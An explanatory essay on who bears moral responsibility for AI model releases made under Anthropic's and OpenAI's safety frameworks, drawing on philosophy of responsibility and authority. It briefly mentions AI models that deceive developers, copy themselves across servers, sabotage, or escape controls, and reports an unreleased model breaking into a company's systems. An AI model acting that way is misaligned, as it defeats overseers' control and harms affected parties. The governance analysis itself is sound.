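# Individual responsibility for AI release decisions made under written safety frameworks

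## Release decisions, safety frameworks and the meanings of responsibility

A release decision is an AI developer's decision to make a model available for use. Since 2023, a growing number of developers have made these decisions under published policies called safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must undergo, the safeguards it needs and, often, who must approve it. Many people work on a release, most of them on only one part. If the model later causes serious harm and people ask who was responsible, several of those who worked on it may be able to say that they followed the framework. The strength of that defense depends on what frameworks require and what "responsible" means.

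Many people contribute to the release of an AI model. One group of researchers trains the model, and another tests what it can do, especially anything dangerous. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic tested how much its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons and how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI models. Engineers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Reviewers inside the company read the results and make a recommendation. Someone approves the release, the company launches the model, and yet another team monitors how it behaves in use.

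Development, testing and release do not follow a strict order. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes machine-learning development as a cycle in which developers keep returning to earlier stages until the model meets criteria they have chosen themselves. Developers also test models during training, just before launch and after it.

An external deployment makes a model available to customers. In an internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, for example to write code or run experiments, and this can begin well before any customer has access. Internal use keeps most would-be criminals away from the model, but some of the dangers that developers test for don't require an outside criminal. METR lists models that automate AI research, models that copy themselves from server to server and models that deceive their own developers.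 For risks like these, the important decision may already have been made before anyone meets to approve a public launch.

### What a safety framework is

AI researchers used to release models roughly as scientists publish results. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, describes a field whose members expected one another to post their code and trained models online promptly, so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI departed from this custom in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, the more capable versions later, out of concern about misuse.

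METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more joined them afterwards, and by March 2025 twelve had published theirs. Developers have since rewritten their policies, which differ on who gives the final approval but share a basic mechanism.

The full mechanism of a safety framework starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in 2025, one threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with a basic scientific education who wanted to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged this by asking what such people could achieve with full access to the model, given money and up to a year, that they could not achieve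 with the online resources of 2023. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must put stronger safeguards in place or, if it cannot, hold the model back. Not all of the twelve policies had every part of this mechanism. Nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting a deployment.

A company complies with its safety framework when it runs the tests, applies the safeguards and gets the approvals that the framework requires. Whether the release is safe depends on what the model and its users then do. A company could therefore violate the framework by skipping a test on a model that turns out to be harmless, or comply fully and still release a model that is dangerous in a way the tests didn't cover.

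That second possibility is realistic because frameworks cover different dangers. In METR's comparison, Meta's policy covered cybersecurity along with chemical and biological risks, while Anthropic's covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. A model whose only dangerous capability was hacking could have crossed a threshold at Meta but none at Anthropic. METR also noted that there was no agreed way to define an "acceptable" level of risk, although the frameworks are meant to keep risk at that level.

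More recent work has not closed the gap. In older forms of risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies and analyses the risks it faces, judges them against its criteria and reduces them until they are acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that safety practices for the most advanced models often fit badly with this process and may even undermine it, and that the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. These findings about the field cannot show that any given release was unsafe, but they make "we passed our own tests" weaker evidence than it would be in an industry with settled standards. Some risk always remains after the safeguards are in place (the residual risk), and a release goes ahead only if someone accepts it.

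### Five senses of "responsible"

In the 1960s the philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Joel Feinberg each tried to list the senses of "responsible", and Feinberg found ten or eleven. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks four or five would have been enough. Five of these senses matter for a release decision.

A person can be responsible for something just by causing it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a guest who breaks a valuable vase because a running child knocks him into it. The guest is part of the cause, but no sensible host would blame him.

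A person can also be responsible for a task, as a lifeguard is responsible for a stretch of beach. This forward-looking sense concerns what someone is supposed to do, and it applies even if nothing goes wrong.

A person is answerable for a decision if others can rightly ask them to explain and justify it. If I drive into your parked car, you can expect an explanation from me before you know whether I was at fault. I might offer a justification (I swerved to avoid a child) or an excuse (the steering failed, though I had maintained the car properly). Either may clear me of blame, but by giving it I accept that it was my place to answer. Duff points out that in everyday morality we have to answer even for innocent accidents. Gardner, following the philosopher J.R. Lucas, complains that theories of responsibility dwell too much on blame, when the person asking "why did you do that?" often just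 wants to understand.

People are blameworthy when they deserve moral criticism for something they did or failed to do. In Duff's account, someone who must answer for a harm deserves blame for it if they have no adequate justification or excuse. Duff also calls this "liability", but keeping that word for the law is clearer. Legal liability is exposure to damages, fines or other penalties, and people can be liable even if they have done nothing wrong. Under one British offence that Duff discusses, a person is guilty of letting pollutants into protected water even if they could not reasonably have known it was happening.

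In a single release, a person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose that an evaluator runs the biological-weapons tests on a new model and follows the written protocol exactly. The testing software, which another team wrote and checked, has an unnoticed fault that cuts off the model's longest answers. As a result, the model scores below the threshold when it should have scored above it. The chief executive, who has the final say at this company, reads a short summary and approves the release. Months later, a customer uses the model to do serious harm.

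The evaluator is part of the cause, since a correct score would have led to stronger safeguards. Testing was her task, and she has to answer for how she did it, but she has a good answer and is not to blame. The chief executive took no part in the test, but he caused the release by approving it. The approval was his task, and he has far more to answer for than she does, including how much time the company allowed for testing and whether anyone checked the evaluators' work.

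The story so far does not settle whether he deserves blame. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) argues that an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's specific mistake to deserve blame, because some kinds of failure are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. So if the chief executive had cut the testing period from six weeks to one, "I didn't know about the software" would be a poor excuse, because one would expect such faults to survive rushed testing. Legal liability might fall on neither of them. Depending on the law, the company might have to pay even if everyone in it had behaved well.

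The evaluator might instead notice that the answers are cut short, find nothing in the protocol about what to do, and pass the score on without comment. Whether she has complied would depend on the framework. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison included an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full capabilities, and under one of those she may have fallen short. Under a framework without such a clause, she could have met every requirement, but she would still be to blame because she knew the score was wrong and other people were relying on it.

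### When a person deserves blame

The two versions of the story differ only in what the evaluator knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists knowledge as one of three conditions for blame that most philosophical accounts share. The others are that the person had some causal influence over what happened and was free to choose. In practice, we can ask what someone knew, what they controlled, and whether they had a reasonable alternative.

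Knowledge includes what a person ought to have known, which is hard to determine with a new technology. The same encyclopedia entry describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, when worms were new. It spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept that excuse from a programmer today, but hardly anyone had experience with worms then, so it is debatable whether he was negligent. AI developers are often in a similar position, except that a company whose framework names biological weapons as a danger cannot later say it had not thought of that danger.

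Control over an AI release is divided among the people who work on it. An evaluator who cannot stop the launch still decides what goes in her report. An engineer with no say over the release date may have full control over whether to mention that a filter fails on one request in fifty. People can therefore be to blame for their own part in a release without being to blame for all of it.

The third condition leads into the dispute about free will. Control, in one standard sense, means that the person could have done otherwise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* names as a central issue whether anyone could have done otherwise if prior causes fix every event. For release decisions, the question is more modest: whether the person had another option that one could fairly expect them to take. Criminal law excuses some people who act under duress, and Duff's example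 is a believable threat to kill the defendant and his family. A launch deadline is not comparable to such a threat. An employee who fears dismissal is in a harder position, but she does have an alternative, and how reasonable it is depends on what happens to people who take it.

### The problem of many hands

A real release involves far more people than the two discussed so far, which makes it harder to say who is responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Moral philosophers had tended to imagine a lone leader who gathers the facts, agonises and acts, and he thought that this left out the most ordinary feature of modern government.

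Thompson rejected both the hierarchical approach, which holds whoever is at the top responsible, and the collective approach, which holds the group responsible. In his later article, he describes how under the hierarchical approach a leader tends to "take responsibility" publicly and suffer very little for it, while the search for anyone else responsible ends early. Holding only the organisation responsible has a different fault, since it treats every member as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

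Thompson's own answer was to focus on individuals and examine their excuses one at a time. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Responsibility in this sense comes in degrees, and Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, adds that we can call one official more responsible than another without deciding how much compensation each should pay.

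Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Somebody may well be responsible for skipping the usual safety precautions when drilling a well, even if nobody is "responsible for the oil spill". Similarly, for an AI release, we can say who decided not to repeat the tests after the final round of training, even if we may be unable to say who caused an attack. Thompson concedes that this approach has limits, because after a real disaster everybody's share of the blame can add up to a total that still looks small beside the harm.

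Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 essay, which Cooper and colleagues (Nissenbaum among them) revisited in 2022. She argued that the events that most visibly cause a computer failure often happen far from where anyone made a decision. She found many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions. Separate teams write separate parts. The finished program relies on other programs, which have their own faults, and it runs on hardware that can also fail.

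The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Its software had errors, but the testing was also inadequate, the manufacturer had exaggerated the machine's reliability, the interface was badly designed, and nobody followed up properly on the accident reports. If some of these failures had not occurred, the others might not have killed anyone.

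Machine learning involves even more people because, as Cooper and colleagues note, developers often build on models that someone else trained, each of which was already the work of many people. They regard tracing a harm back through all this work as technically difficult but possible. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, are more sceptical of the problem itself, and think that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that shared action leaves a shortfall of individual responsibility. Cases where nobody is responsible for anything are worth separating from cases that look similar from outside but where several people are each responsible for a different part of what went wrong. The release with the faulty test score and the rushed schedule looks much more like the second kind.

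Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands was to create more roles with more precisely defined duties, so that people would know in advance whom to hold to account. A safety framework that names a tester, a reviewer and an approver ought to help in a similar way. But people may treat a precisely defined duty as the limit of their responsibility. The tester and the reviewer can each truthfully say they did their job, and the approver can truthfully say they relied on both.

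People disagree about what responsibility each person involved in a release still has once everyone has followed the safety framework. Some think that someone who has honestly done the assigned job has done enough. Others think that everyone involved must still judge the release for themselves. A third group places the responsibility on the company and its leaders, who wrote the framework and chose to launch.

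## Who decides under the written frameworks, and what they leave to judgment

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed rules about who makes release decisions. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive makes it jointly with one other officer. Neither company relies on test scores alone. Someone must also conclude that the safeguards are good enough, and the frameworks leave much to that person's judgment.

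### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released publicly and the riskiest of those only its staff use. It must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the comments. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will do about developing and deploying the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal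 comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The exception involves marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The policy leaves open who determines whether the role was major. Presumably the two officers do, at least at first, which would mean they decide when a limit on their own authority applies.

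The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two officers, and no rule on who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer. An officer who can refuse to sign constrains the chief executive, but much less so if the chief executive can appoint a replacement.

Risk Reports come out on a schedule, so a launch will often fall between two of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions, and Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. But the procedure of drafting, criticism and joint approval applies, as written, to Risk Reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer might therefore approve a particular launch by relying on a report from two months earlier. When Anthropic starts using a model that belongs in a Risk Report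 internally between reports, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The company must therefore answer for the decision whether or not anything went wrong.

Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research) and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review, under a change Anthropic (2026) announced in April. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they will usually comment after the two officers have made their decision. Anthropic intends to work toward finishing the external review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs.

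About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy. Anthropic limits this check to procedural compliance and excludes "substantive outcomes". A clean result would therefore show that the designated people had read and signed the required reports, but it would not be evidence that signing was the correct decision.

Version 3.4 also changed who inside the company receives the unredacted Risk Report. Previously all staff with regular clearance were to receive it. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because it considers some of the information too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The change affects who could later be to blame for keeping quiet, because blame depends partly on what a person knew. An employee who received the full report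 can hardly claim not to have known about a danger it described, but a colleague who saw only the redacted version might have a good excuse.

### OpenAI's single decision-maker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, applies to each significant deployment separately. Staff compile a Capabilities Report with the results of tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If the model has reached a threshold in one of these areas, they also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.

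Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. It determines whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI wants these requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

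The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. This person also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This rule is sensible because a committee that can block a decision by failing to meet could also block an urgent safety measure. However, the rule also lets leadership approve a launch without the group when someone is in a hurry.

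The board of directors oversees the chief executive and may reverse a decision "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can examine the process and demand reports.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff in unnamed teams, who compile the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports |
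| Recommends | No formal advisory body; colleagues and usually outsiders comment on the draft | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Must also approve in some cases | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if a comparison with other developers plays a major role | Nobody |
| Can overrule | The policy sets out no procedure beyond the board's ordinary powers | Board |
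| Hears afterwards | Board and Trust, promptly after approval | Safety and Security Committee has access to the process, with no set timetable |
| Changes the framework | The two officers propose, and the board approves after consulting the Trust | Safety Advisory Group recommends, and leadership decides |

It is simpler to say who decided under OpenAI's arrangement, because exactly one person always makes the decision. But the public may not learn who that person was, because OpenAI commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments but not to naming the delegate if the chief executive used one.

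The last row of the table, on who can approve changes to the rules, may matter as much as the others. An OpenAI chief executive who finds a rule inconvenient can approve a change to it after hearing from a group he or she appointed. At Anthropic, the same change would need the board's approval.

### One model on its way through OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model called Kestrel, which is unusually good at biology. The lead evaluator reports that Kestrel scored above the warning level on the automated tests. She adds that her team had no time to test it with the newest software tools, which might have raised the score.

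The Safety Advisory Group could now order what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The chair decides against it because the group will treat Kestrel as having "High" capability anyway. In biology, "High" means that a model can give meaningful help to novices who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. This rating requires strong safeguards before an external release.

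In the Safeguards Report, an engineer writes that Kestrel refuses dangerous requests and that a second model takes about six hours to detect suspicious accounts. Testers the company hired to attack Kestrel found one way around the refusals, which the engineer has fixed. Two members of the group think six hours is too slow. The chair recommends releasing Kestrel only to vetted laboratories for the first month.

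The chief executive has delegated the decision to the head of products, who rejects the one-month limit and releases Kestrel to everybody, because a competitor already sells a similar model with weaker safeguards. The board's committee receives the file and does nothing.

The evaluator would have to justify her choice of tests and explain why they fell short, since OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything a determined adversary could get out of a model with the best tools available. She has a decent answer because she disclosed the problem in her report. The engineer might have to explain why he trusted his fix, since attackers who find one way around a safeguard often find another.

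The chair's decision to skip the deep dive and treat Kestrel as High is harder to defend, even though it sounds cautious. The chair may have missed evidence that Kestrel belonged at the next level, "Critical", which covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat or could carry out the whole process of making one without human help. Models at that level need safeguards even during development. The two members who objected to the six-hour delay might have to explain how firmly they objected and whether the written reasons sent to the head of products mentioned their objection.

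The head of products has the most to explain, since she had the recommendation and overrode it. The chief executive did not make the decision about Kestrel, but he chose to give it to someone whose job is to sell products. The committee's members would have to say what they read and why they did not ask the board to reverse the decision.

It is unclear whether the head of products broke the rules. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do. The group did not think they did, at least without the one-month limit. But leadership may reject the group's recommendations and makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept residual risk. The more natural reading is that she was entitled to substitute her own view of what was sufficient. If so, everybody in the story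 could have complied with the framework, even though the only body assigned to assess the safeguards had advised against the release that took place.

### OpenAI's reorganisation and unfinished revision

It has become harder to say who fills the roles in these decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July 2026. According to the report, OpenAI gave the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with one owner for biological risk and another for cybersecurity, and described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

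OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The two accounts conflict over whether a preparedness team still exists, but in both, different people are now responsible for different risks.

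That changes who gathers and interprets the evidence. On paper, the chief executive's authority and the Safety Advisory Group's role are unchanged. Specialists in separate teams may well know more about their own subject, but there may be no one below the head of safety who is clearly responsible for a danger that crosses subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking ability to escape the controls on its biological knowledge. A clear line of reporting to one named executive helps, provided outsiders know about it, but OpenAI had not publicly named that executive before the dispute.

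Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. By then, OpenAI had found that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the framework dated from 2023, when such capabilities were still hypothetical. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI planned to involve outside organisations in the revision.

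OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by the start of December 2026, although it wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to do so before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also committed to halting further development of any model at that level until it had specified matching safeguards and security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first Critical model under the existing framework. The announcement included a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so OpenAI may have set the missing standard there. The framework itself still doesn't specify what safeguards and controls would allow development to resume.

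Newer statements describe the process more loosely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. That is an improvement on a process that concentrates on the public launch, since much can go wrong before then. But the post says only that OpenAI's determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every deployment within its scope. The post is probably not meant to replace that formal rule, and the wording may just be loose, but nobody outside the company can be sure until the new framework appears.

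Outsiders have begun to gather some of the evidence. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The published terms he describes give the assessors no say in whether a model ships, though their work can make it harder for the person who decides to plead ignorance.

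### The words that somebody has to interpret

OpenAI defines severe harm quite precisely, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't define when safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of it. The Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, how it could cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already create. The framework doesn't weight these factors or set a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm. One member might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance and another only one in a million, and both would be applying the rule faithfully.

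Even the definition of severe harm varies between OpenAI's documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall well below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. The companion document also requires residual risk to stay within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate" safety margins. It commits OpenAI to recording why it finds a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. The judgment is no easier as a result, but the record makes it harder for the person who made it to invent better reasons later.

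At Anthropic, the approvers must decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. The second decision requires judgment because testing can't establish how to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small added chance of a pandemic. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually determine which arguments for safety are good enough.

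Anthropic's experience with strict written rules was mixed. Its first policy, from 2023, required a round of tests every three months. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy specified. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and that the delay had produced better tests. The new policy extended the interval to six months and replaced some numerical requirements, such as devoting 1% of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities, with a general duty to match the effort a likely adversary would make.

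Anthropic's complaint about the old rules is believable, since a three-month deadline can push a team to test often rather than well. But people could tell that the company had missed the deadline only because it was a number. It would be much harder to show that Anthropic had failed to match the efforts of a likely adversary, because that would depend on someone's judgment of what adversaries do. So a company that makes its rules more flexible may make better decisions, but "we complied" becomes a weaker defense because there are fewer ways to fail to comply.

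Thresholds have the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It said that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company has since revised the threshold's definition more than once. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

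Suppose AI tools speed up research enormously while other sources of progress decline, so that the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic has decided that this would not count as a doubling, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a constant pace gives no strong reason to expect that. The choice is reasonable, but people made it, and a different one could have triggered stronger precautions earlier.

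Clauses on competitors leave the most room for judgment. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other company has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are serious, but the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's release can therefore affect that judgment without OpenAI having to announce it, and the person deciding can still say that no requirement was lowered, as Kestrel's head of products surely would have.

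### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

The question of competitors led Anthropic to make a much larger change. The previous generation of its policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates its plans for itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

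Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk to society depends on every developer. If one careful company kept a promise to stop and build better safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could become more dangerous as a result. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It has a separate, more practical reason for no longer listing the exact safeguards that future models will need: it found such lists too rigid.

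Some narrow commitments to delay survive. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If all the competitors at that level can make strong arguments for their own safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation that motivated the rewrite. Because "highly capable" refers to automating AI research, neither applies to a model whose only dangerous ability is helping people make biological weapons. For those models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, but doesn't guarantee that they will be enough.

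Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. The company's best reply is that it had always called the policy a living document, and that it published the new version and its reasons for the change. This shows that outsiders had warning that the rules could change, but not that they were wrong to rely on this one. A commitment to stop regardless of competitors is meant to hold even when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before that point. An employee who joined because of the commitment, or a legislator who thought it made regulation less urgent, would have a fair complaint.

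The argument about competitors gives some reason to think the change was wise. If a lone pause really would make things worse, keeping the promise would mean putting Anthropic's reputation ahead of other people's safety. But every developer can argue that its own pause would only hand the lead to someone worse, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument also rests on a prediction about what rivals would do, made by people whose company profits if they believe it. Anthropic seems aware of the danger. When it relies on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead in a high-risk situation, it must analyse those competitors, explain what role the comparison played, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. These duties make the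 argument harder to use carelessly, but Anthropic's own officers, board and Trust still decide how much weight to give it.

In April 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy, partly because readers had found some of the new language unclear. It stated that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it, and that this had already been true under version 3.0. In the current policy, Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment in such cases to make its models safer. Neither statement obliges it to do anything, but they do mean that an executive who approves a dangerous release can't claim that the policy left no choice.

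## The view that following the framework is enough

On the view that following the framework is enough, an engineer who builds a filter or an evaluator who runs a biology test fulfills most of their moral duty by doing that task honestly. If the framework is reasonable, neither also has to decide whether the company should release the model.

No developer or philosopher seems to have defended this view in full. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, presents safety frameworks as a way for companies to manage a few extreme risks. This advice is for companies and doesn't settle what obligations an individual engineer has. The view is mainly an argument one can build from philosophical work on authority, and it also describes how people in large organisations ordinarily behave.

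The closest philosophical parallel to this view concerns soldiers. According to *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023), David Estlund thinks that soldiers can have a duty to obey orders to fight in an unjust war, provided that their state is a democracy whose laws and policies tend to track what ought to be done, and that the order results from an honest mistake about the justice of the war. An AI company is not a democracy, and most of the people a bad release would hurt had no say in it. Still, if Estlund is even roughly right, an honest participant in a mistaken release may have done nothing wrong.

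### Why leave the decision to others

To judge a whole release, an evaluator would need to know a great deal outside her own field. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers work out who might misuse a model, and how, by commissioning forecasts, surveying experts, rehearsing attacks in tabletop exercises and studying the history of similar technologies. Much of this work happens outside the company, and nobody could repeat it alone in the week before a launch. Many employees also lack access to the full evidence, as with Anthropic's redacted Risk Reports. Lacuna's *The Right to Object in War* gives soldiers' limited information and time as a reason for them to defer too, though it adds that a promise to follow orders has limits. That promise doesn't cover what a person knows better than anyone else, such as the flaws in her own test.

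Launch pressure is another reason to defer to the framework. Months before a release, a company can calmly decide what it will do if a model turns out to help novices make weapons. That is harder once it has a finished model, a launch date and a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum values "if-then" rules partly because they set the trigger for stronger safeguards before the danger appears. Letting people judge each release afresh would not necessarily make the company more cautious, because everyone would have permission to set the framework aside. A head of products who felt sure that a model was harmless could use that permission to skip a test.

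Colleagues also need to be able to trust one another's work. Suppose an evaluator privately thinks the company should not release a model, so she picks the harshest of three defensible scoring methods. An engineer thinks the same model will speed up medical research, so he picks the test that makes his filter look best. Both are following their consciences, but the reviewers receive two slanted reports and can't tell how much the writer's views shaped each one. They would be better off if both people reported what they found and gave any opinion about the release separately.

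The last argument is that people can divide moral work as they divide technical work, which philosophers call the division of moral labour. A defence lawyer doesn't have to decide whether her client is guilty before she argues for him. The prosecutor, judge and jury have their own parts, and the trial should get closer to the truth than any of them would alone. But the lawyer could hardly rely on the trial if she saw that the jury was asleep. A release process can fail in a similar way. If the reviewers assume that the chief executive will weigh the risks, and the chief executive assumes that the reviewers already have, nobody does the most important part of the work.

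### Raz on rules and authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz defends his long-held answer to the question of what could justify submitting your will to someone else's. His central idea, which Owens quotes in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, is that authority "removes the decision from one person to another".

Raz noticed that promises and rules don't work like ordinary reasons. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. She is a bit tired, and a neighbour has invited her to a nice brunch. Both are real reasons to skip the lunch, and without the promise they might be enough, but because she promised, she shouldn't act on them. Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. The promise also gives her an ordinary reason to turn up, and Raz calls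 the two together a protected reason.

The excluded reasons still exist. In another of Heuer's examples, a parent promises to choose a school purely for the child's sake, and the best school is expensive and far away. The parent ought to ignore the fees and the commute when choosing, but they are still a burden. A promise also doesn't exclude every reason. If an elderly relative urgently needs help, the person with the lunch appointment may well be right to break it.

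An engineer can treat a framework in much the same way. Suppose it requires stronger safeguards for a model with dangerous biological abilities, and he thinks the threshold is too cautious. The delay to medical research is a real drawback, and he can complain about it, but it doesn't justify skipping the safeguards. The people who wrote the rule have presumably already considered that delay. They have not considered a fault in this month's testing software that cuts off the model's answers, so an evaluator who finds one has a new reason to speak up, which the framework doesn't exclude.

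Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes this limit as a matter of jurisdiction. A rule can exclude even very weighty reasons, but only those within its jurisdiction.

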